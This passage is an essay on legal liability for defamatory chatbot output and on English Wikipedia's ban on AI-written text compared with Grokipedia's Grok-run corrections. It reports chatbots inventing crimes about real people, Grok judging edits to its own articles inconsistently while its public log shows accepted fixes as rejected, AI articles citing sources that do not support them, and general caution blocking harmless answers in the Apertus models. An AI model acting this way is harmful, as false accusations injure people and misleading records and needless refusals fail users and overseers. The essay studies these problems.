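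AEI welcomes this result because it gives other AI companies a reason to reduce errors. Goldman is less comfortable with the comparison to industry practice, because a company as big as OpenAI largely sets the standard a court will judge it by. A standard based on common practice also does little for victims if every company omits the same useful check.

The court's objection to automatic liability is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a claim by a plaintiff with better evidence. Suppose the mayor could show that the model never opened the page it cited for the bribe, and that opening it would have taken little effort and revealed the mistake. He would then have evidence of a specific failure, which Walters lacked. This would be a strong argument for negligence but a weaker one for actual malice, because failing to check a statement is different from knowing that it is probably false.

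### After the subject complains

A company can learn from a complaint that a statement is false. Volokh argues that continuing to publish the statement after learning this may be evidence of actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI had this knowledge when ChatGPT answered Riehl.

Starbuck says he contacted Google through social media in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he dates after those letters, between August 14 and October 17. The statements include claims that he had sexually assaulted women, shot a man, and taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

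Neither side gave the court the letters. Adams held that the letters might have described the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and that those people might have been able to act but chosen not to. Starbuck will have to prove each of these points. If the letters mentioned only the riot, for instance, Google could say that it had no warning about the shooting.

A chatbot can generate a new false accusation each time, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who complains about one. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no rule that required this at such an early stage. One crude remedy is a fixed reply, like the one Microsoft gave Copilot about the German court reporter. A company could do the same for anyone who complains, but users would then also lose accurate information about that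 person.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't dismiss it without evidence from either side. Like the count of users, the admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot may repeat whatever a question assumes and has no special access to its developers' motives. Internal messages from Google's engineers would be much better evidence.

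Keene may have a stronger argument about notice. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after June 27, and that it apologized each time and blamed an AI error. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint alleges that on June 15, 2026, an overview again described him as serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina. That is almost exactly what he says an overview showed users a year earlier. If he can prove the earlier complaints and the repeated claim, Google couldn't easily argue that the error was new and unforeseeable.

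Some of the other statements Keene added are weaker grounds for his claim. An overview allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026. Keene denies having been a kingpin, but he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy, and Google could argue that the word exaggerates something true. In the earlier ruling, Durkin did not let Keene proceed over the statement that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

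### Harm that spreads without the subject's knowledge

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, which was another reason he lost. Riehl was the only known reader of the accusation, and he disproved it almost immediately. Starbuck alleges emotional distress, including fear that someone will attack his family over crimes he didn't commit. Adams held that this was enough for Starbuck's claim to continue even under Tennessee law, which doesn't presume harm. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and none of the rulings described here has done so since.

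The people most harmed by a false accusation may never learn of it. Krueger and Osler call one form of this "AI gossip". They define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something "juicy" about an absent subject. Juicy information isn't common knowledge and usually suggests that the subject has broken a moral, legal or social norm. They argue that chatbot output has the same structure and can do similar damage, though they don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives for gossiping.

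Krueger and Osler write that a chatbot can pass gossip to a user, or to other AI systems through text that ends up in their training data. Several chatbots described the reporter Kevin Roose with hostility, and he found out only because friends and readers sent him screenshots. AI researchers think later models learned this hostility from online discussions of his article about Microsoft's chatbot. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the hostile answers to particular texts.

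A chatbot's false allegation can harm someone whether or not it counts as gossip. If an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, reads that she was convicted of theft, and hires somebody else, the applicant has still lost the job. Whether the answer is gossip matters more to the philosophy of gossip, since critics could object that gossip requires an intention to share a secret, which a language model may not have.

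She would also have trouble using defamation law. She can't complain about a statement she has never seen, so the company may never receive the notice that would help her prove fault. Asking the chatbot about herself might not reveal the statement, because the chatbot can give different users different answers to the same question. The best record of what the chatbot told the employer may be in the company's logs, which she has no reason to request.

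### The duty to keep personal data accurate

Under European data protection law, a person can challenge a false statement about them without showing that it damaged their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. This duty covers a wrong birthday as well as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, and it applies even before anybody complains.

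Holmen's case is the best-known attempt to apply this duty to a false accusation by a chatbot. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which could have convinced a reader that it was about him. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb helped him file a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the output and correct the model.

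noyb argues that a disclaimer doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. The regulation supports this reading, since it requires organizations to correct inaccurate data, not to warn people about it. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but noyb said the false information might still be inside the model. The authority doesn't seem to have published a decision.

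It is difficult to define what counts as correcting a language model, because it has no entry for each person that a company could edit, as a database does. A filter can block the accusation but leaves the model just as likely to generate it. Further training can make the accusation less likely, but the model may still produce it when somebody words the question differently. A regulator would have to decide which of these is a "reasonable step".

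The duty also protects only people. The Munich court held that the GDPR didn't apply to the publishers because they were companies, so they had to rely on German law protecting a business's reputation. The court added that the EU's AI Act was no substitute, since at most it would have let them complain to a supervisory authority.

### Treating defamatory output as a design defect

In 2023, the media law scholar Nina Brown proposed treating defamatory output as a defect in a product's design. Under American product liability law, a design can be defective if the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. A plaintiff would argue about how the company built the product rather than whether an employee knew a particular sentence was false.

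An invented example shows how a court might weigh the cost of checking accusations. Suppose an encyclopedia has 5.6 million articles, 560 of which contain a false accusation. Before publication, the company could have a second model check every accusation against the cited page, at an average cost of two cents per article. This would cost $112,000 in total, or $400 for each false accusation prevented if the check caught half of them. Many courts would probably consider that reasonable, but they would also have to consider how many true, well-sourced statements the check removed by mistake.

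This approach would help people who don't know they have been accused, because companies would have a reason to add the check before anyone complained. It also addresses Goldman's concern, since a plaintiff could point to a feasible design that no company in the industry had adopted. It would not impose the automatic liability that the Georgia court rejected, because a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would win.

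However, product liability law developed mainly around physical injuries, and courts have often been reluctant to apply it to words and ideas. The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle. The jury that rejected Falwell's libel claim still awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988 because he had not met the actual malice standard. Public figures who sue over a design defect could face the same objection, so the proposal would probably help private people more.

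The proposal doesn't necessarily require new legislation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general legal principles, including those on compensation for harm, can deal with AI as they have dealt with earlier technologies. He worries that laws written for one technology become outdated and that large companies shape them to their advantage. But judges can develop general principles only when somebody sues, which again leaves out people who don't know they have been accused.

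### When the publisher is an encyclopedia

American law treats a website that hosts other people's writing differently from one that writes its own. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating a host as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so this law generally protects its host, the Wikimedia Foundation. John Seigenthaler could have sued the contributor who defamed him, but the foundation had a strong defense.

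Grokipedia has no comparable group of volunteers, since its owner's model writes many of its entries. Section 230 also doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), Volokh and another law professor, Jane Bambauer, explain why they think the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case.

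The owner could reply that a model only rearranges what other people have published. This is a poor defense of an invented accusation, because no source contains it. It is more plausible for parts of Grokipedia that came from somewhere else. No American court seems to have ruled on an AI-written encyclopedia, but the wording of Section 230 suggests these answers:

| How the false sentence entered the article | Is the owner likely to count as an author? |
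| --- | --- |
| Grok copied it unchanged from Wikipedia | Probably not, since Wikipedia's volunteers wrote it |
| Grok added it to an article copied from Wikipedia | Yes, for that sentence |
| Grok wrote it from retrieved sources | Yes, especially if the sources don't make the accusation |
| A reader suggested the exact words and Grok accepted them | Unclear, since the reader wrote them but the owner's model approved them |

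Some other parts of a defamation claim are also easier to prove against an encyclopedia. Its readers didn't write a prompt and they expect facts, so its owner would find it harder to use the argument that succeeded against Walters. Grokipedia has labelled articles as fact-checked by Grok, which weakens any disclaimer. Publication is easier to prove too. Adams cites a federal ruling that the law presumes somebody read an article in a circulated periodical, and a court might well apply the same reasoning to a public web page.

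Notice could also matter more, because an encyclopedia article stays the same until someone changes it. If the mayor reports the sentence about the bribe and it is still there a month later, the owner can't say that the model unpredictably generated it again. But the mayor would still have to prove actual malice, which could be difficult if Grok handles complaints without any employee reading them, because the owner could argue that no person knew the sentence was false. The mayor's best reply would be that a company shows reckless disregard for the truth if it arranges never to read complaints about false accusations. Adams noted that few courts have considered how to apply the requirement of personal knowledge to AI, so the mayor couldn't be sure of winning.

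## Whether public reference works should admit AI-written text

A mayor whom a language model falsely accuses can sue only after the accusation is public. An encyclopedia could prevent some of these accusations by refusing text written by language models, or it could publish the text and rely on corrections. English Wikipedia has chosen to refuse it, while Grokipedia publishes it.

### How English Wikipedia came to ban AI text

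English Wikipedia's editors discussed a ban in 2023 but decided it would be too harsh, because some of them were saving time by using models. In August 2025 they adopted a narrower measure that lets an administrator delete certain AI-generated articles at once, instead of waiting about a week for a discussion to finish. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* includes a comment that generating bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". The measure covers only articles with unmistakable traces of a chatbot, such as a sentence addressed to the person who wrote the prompt.

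A guideline against using models to generate new articles from scratch followed on November 24, 2025. It still described models as potentially useful tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). It didn't cover AI text in existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). One attempt to broaden it failed. On March 20, 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to ban using models to generate or rewrite article content, Quartz reported. The 42 voters were a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, so the vote is weak evidence of what the rest think. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

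One of the two exceptions to English Wikipedia's ban lets editors ask a model to suggest changes to their own prose, as long as they review the changes and the model adds no content. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models at first allowed "refinements", but within a week Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) gave the wording as the narrower "basic copyedits". Basic copyediting means fixing spelling and punctuation or splitting an overlong sentence. Wikipedia's information page on large language models classes anything that needs fundamental rephrasing as rewriting, which the ban covers.

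Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation allows the raw output only in a draft area, labeled as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. Both exceptions apply to content that somebody has already written, so the model has less influence over which facts and sources are included.

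For all other model text, the burden of proof is on whoever adds or restores it. An editor who is nearly certain that a passage came from a model may remove it without identifying a false or slanted sentence. The contributor may try to show that the passage meets the content rules, but the information page warns that other editors may dispute this. The verifiability policy is less strict, since it requires only a source that supports each statement.

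Software now looks for some of this text. Since December 5, 2025, a filter has logged edits that may be AI-generated, and since September 16, 2026, it has also looked for citations that may come from a chatbot. On September 24, English Wikipedia began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other language editions followed on October 8. A careful contributor can remove the hidden data, so the warning probably works best on people who don't know the rule.

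### Grokipedia's correction process

On Grokipedia, Grok writes articles and also decides whether to correct them. A logged-in reader can highlight a passage and suggest a change, and Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion and makes any approved changes. Grok also suggests changes itself, and an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research center, found that it had become the main source of suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

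A model that judges complaints about its own work may repeat its original mistake, such as misreading a source. Grok's decisions on Grokipedia edits can also depend on how a reader words the request. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* describes a request to verify a quotation in Musk's biography that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates. Grok rejected the request as unnecessary, but it accepted a similar one worded differently and added the kind of information it had earlier declined to add. Wikipedia's editors can be inconsistent too, but other editors can overrule them.

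In spring 2026, the correction process stopped without announcement. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks, then examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April, and its decisions on readers' suggestions fell to almost zero after April 25. To check whether Grok was still changing articles out of sight, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the articles' text had changed.

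Before the freeze, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual corrections, so a large number of bad suggestions is unlikely to have caused the freeze. The high approval rate doesn't show that Grok judged the corrections well, because the rate would also be high if Grok accepted nearly everything.

The record of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. A mass rewrite on March 14 changed many of the passages readers had highlighted, and the site then relabeled accepted suggestions as rejected because it could no longer find those passages. Nine of the ten accepted changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain them. Anyone using this log to audit Grok would think it had refused corrections it had made.

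Readers kept sending about 216 suggestions a week during the freeze. One frequent contributor said a company employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give a status update. In September, Grok resumed updating articles and acting on readers' requests, and version 0.3 came out on September 30.

The freeze shows the danger of depending on one company's system, but it isn't evidence that models can't write encyclopedia articles. Mistakes can also last for months on Wikipedia, as the false biography of John Seigenthaler did. Any reader who noticed that mistake could have removed it, though, while Grokipedia's readers could only request a correction and wait.

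### The argument for a ban

Wikipedia's case for refusing model text has four premises:

1. Model text often breaks the rules on sourcing, neutrality and original research.
2. Its faults are hard to see.
3. Checking it costs volunteers more time than producing it costs the contributor.
4. People would add more of it than volunteers could check.

If all four are true, a general ban will probably protect articles better than judging each passage separately. This also depends on editors recognizing enough AI-written text for the ban to matter, and on the ban not keeping out much good work.

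#### Failed verification

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programs bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes using Pangram, an AI detector, to check 3,078 articles that program participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half the staff spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing those 178.

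The staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source for information it didn't contain. A program that checked only whether each source exists would have missed most of these failures.

Wiki Education didn't report the same check on articles that people had written themselves, and newcomers also misuse sources. A long article is also likely to contain an error somewhere. If each of 40 citations had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be an 87% chance of at least one bad citation. But in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed the check, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness would produce. Pangram may have caught mainly text that people pasted from a chatbot with little editing, so the result applies best to that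 use.

These failures are also good evidence that the faults are hard to see, since most of the text Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick read. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an example from WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers repair AI-written articles. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French sources, and the French one was about a different organism. Many English-speaking readers couldn't have discovered this even by opening the source.

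Editors have also lost a way of deciding whose work to check. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), chief technology officer Sage Ross explains that editors used to trust contributors whose writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can now produce such writing with a model. Promoters can also use a chatbot to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, which used to take them effort.

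#### The cost of checking

Suppose a contributor generates an article with 30 citations in five minutes, and a volunteer needs four minutes to check each citation. Checking them all takes two hours, 24 times as long as generating the article. These times are invented, but Wiki Education's staff spent a month on 178 articles, which suggests that the imbalance is real.

An AI agent can make the problem much worse. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair that such an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

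*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* gives the best-known estimate of how much AI text Wikipedia receives. It used two detectors on new articles from August 2024, with thresholds set to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of about 3,000 English articles, and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. Some of the flagged English articles promoted businesses or political interests, while others were on harmless subjects.

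If a detector flagged exactly 5% of the articles, or 150, and caught every AI-written one, about 29 of the 150 would be false alarms, and the true share of AI-written articles would be about 4%. The detector probably missed some AI text, which would make the true share higher.

Later figures cover only Wiki Education's students. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (Wiki Education, July 2026) shows that the share of the students' work that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after the organization began giving guidance and warnings. Much of that work was drafts and exercises, so the figure can't be compared directly with the one for new articles. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 estimate for English Wikipedia as a whole.

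The time volunteers spend checking AI-written text doesn't necessarily justify a ban, because the contributor could do the checking. When Pangram flags a student's text in a live article, Wiki Education's staff remove it and ask the student to quote the passage that supports each claim. If the student can do this, the staff consider the text acceptable. In the example above, the contributor would spend the two hours checking, and the volunteer would only have to compare 30 sentences with 30 short quotations.

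That is a fairer test of the text than asking where it came from. But Wiki Education pays staff to correspond with its students, while Wikipedia's volunteers would have to correspond with strangers, some of whom might ask a chatbot to invent the quotations. A ban is simpler to administer, which is probably its main advantage.

### Biased editors and visible disputes

Critics of Wikipedia say its human editors are biased too. Quillette (2026) argues that Wikipedia gives power to people with the most time and energy, which favors activists, and that Democratic editors outnumber Republicans by about three to one. As described earlier, there is some evidence of a modest leftward slant in Wikipedia's coverage of American politics.

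This objection doesn't weaken the argument about verification, since human editors' bias doesn't justify accepting a citation that doesn't support its sentence. It would be a good reason to admit model text if models were less biased, but Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the comparison of the two encyclopedias' news sources, doubts that they can be. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, he accepts that Wikipedia is biased but argues that a model trained on the same data will reproduce the bias. He adds that a model can create an "illusion of consensus" because its single confident answer hides the underlying disagreements.

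In their study for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mohammadi and Yasseri also argue that open editing has an advantage even when the editors are biased. DiResta and Robertson quote their view that it "renders bias visible and contestable through edits, disputes, and deliberation", while AI authorship hides bias inside the model. The two encyclopedias differ in what happens to a disputed sentence:

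| | English Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it | Almost anyone, on most pages | Grok |
| Who settles a disagreement | Other editors, in a public discussion | Grok |
| What outsiders can inspect | Earlier versions of the article and the discussion | A log of suggestions, parts of which are wrong |

As the subject of an article, DiResta could present evidence on the article's discussion page on Wikipedia, talk to editors and appeal. But on Grokipedia she could only report the false claims about her group to a chatbot and wait, without knowing whether it was processing her report.

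Being able to contest an article doesn't guarantee a good result. Few readers look at an article's history and, as Quillette complains, long disputes favor people with time to spare. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles because their AI content was entirely hallucinated, but other editors stopped the deletions. Wikipedia's bias is easier to find and challenge than Grokipedia's, but that doesn't show there is less of it.

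It is also a better argument against Grokipedia's closed process than against AI writing. An AI-written encyclopedia could publish every version of its articles and let readers appeal to a person. AI text on Wikipedia is already as open to challenge as any other text there, so the main argument for Wikipedia's ban is the work of checking such text.

### Better models

Models have improved since students wrote the articles that Wiki Education reviewed. Jimmy Wales acknowledged this in June 2026 but said that hallucination was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). In September, Ross said that current models can get facts right and find relevant sources, but usually fail to match each claim to a source that supports it.

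At the same event, Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that he could always find some way his students' flagged text failed verification. But finding one failure in a text is easy, as the calculation with 40 citations shows. These are experienced people's impressions of whichever chatbots contributors happen to use, not tests of particular models. An agent that opens each source and compares it with the sentence would probably do much better than a chatbot that a student asks for a finished paragraph.

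A blind test would provide better evidence. Reviewers could check every citation in new articles by newcomers, experienced editors and the best current agents, without knowing which group had written each article. If the agents made no more errors than the experienced editors, the first premise would no longer hold for sourcing. Editors could then vote to relax the rule. They have already changed their rules on AI text three times in eight months.

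Even if the citations were accurate, thousands of articles written by one model could all have the same slant. Volunteers with different politics sometimes correct one another, but a model that reviews its own work may not detect what it habitually leaves out.

### Enforcing a ban

A ban works only if editors can tell which text came from a model, and according to the information page, they very often can't be nearly certain. The guideline requires more than signs of style before editors penalize anyone, because some people write like language models. 林 reports that even a very high detector score isn't enough for speedy deletion. If 29 of the 150 articles flagged in the 2024 estimate were false alarms, deleting all 150 would remove about one human-written article for every four written by AI.

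Mistakes of this kind also harm contributors. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and calls seeking a remedy "bruising". This is one side of a continuing dispute, so it illustrates the possible harm without showing how common it is.

Some AI text gets through unnoticed. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text its detector, Pangram, misses, and some tools exist to make AI text look human. A ban may even encourage contributors to hide that they used a model, since their text will probably be removed if they admit it.

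A rule can reduce AI text even if it doesn't catch all of it. Based on earlier trends, Wiki Education expected about 25% of its participants to add AI text to articles in the second half of 2025, but the AI detector Pangram flagged additions by only 5%. The 25% is a projection, and the participants had training, automatic warnings and teachers who could follow up. Most Wikipedia editors have none of these, so the ban alone has probably had a smaller effect.

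A ban on AI prose also doesn't keep AI text out of the sources that articles cite. The French technology publication Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites with largely AI-generated content. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) describes a moderation tool for these sites that Wikimédia France and Next are working on together. Without such tools, an editor who writes without AI could still repeat a model's mistakes from a cited source.

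### Models as advisers

Wikipedia's ban doesn't stop editors from using models for advice. In fall 2025, Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill out an anonymous survey each time they used AI in their Wikipedia work. Of 102 responses, 87% described AI as helpful, though this doesn't show that its advice was right. The students used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and compare their drafts with the assignment's requirements, and none reported using it to draft text.

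Finding gaps may be the most valuable of these uses, because readers can't tell from the article alone that a view is missing. A model could list the positions it finds in the sources on the dam, and an editor could look up any that the article lacks. If the model lists a view that nobody holds, the editor will find no source for it. But an editor who relies only on the model's list may miss the views it omits.

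Models can also point out biased wording. In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, GPT-4 removed most of the words that editors had removed but made too many other changes. A tool that highlighted suspect words and left the rewriting to an editor would avoid those extra changes.

### Safeguards for works that publish AI text

A publisher that wants a model to write its articles could adopt narrower rules, each aimed at a particular fault.

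A reference work could have the model draft only from sources that a person has chosen. This would keep out planted pages, and any claim that appeared in none of the sources would plainly be an error. But whoever chose the sources could slant the article. The model could also distort the sources, as the news assistants did when they added words of judgment to broadcasters' reporting, or leave out minority views when summarizing. Nobody seems to have measured how much this rule improves whole encyclopedia articles. Wiki Education favors a stricter version for newcomers, in which they start from a list of sources and write the summary themselves.

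Checking each claim against its citation has the most support, because it addresses the fault that Wiki Education found most often. Software could do the first check. Suppose an article has 40 cited claims, ten of which are unsupported, and a program catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags three supported ones. An editor would then examine 12 claims instead of 40 but miss one unsupported claim. A Wikipedia volunteer has built such a checker with AI, though Lebleu says it still makes mistakes. This kind of program also wouldn't detect omissions, such as an article leaving out the farmers.

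A third rule would require the model to name whoever holds a disputed view. It would have helped when Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact. The publisher should also check that the cited page attributes the view to that person, since the assistants sometimes credited opinions to the wrong people. Deciding which claims are disputed is the hard part, as it is for human writers.

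Finally, a model could decline to make serious accusations against private people. A workable threshold, from Wikipedia's policy on living people, is whether a court has convicted the person. General caution works poorly because it also blocks harmless answers, as it seemed to do in the Apertus models. A better design would let the model write the rest of the biography but hold back any accusation until someone had read the sources. This would delay or exclude some true accusations, but the review has to come before publication because a private person may not know that the article exists and may have no effective way to complain. While Grokipedia's reviews were frozen for roughly five months, even someone who reported a false accusation could not have had it removed through the site's own process.
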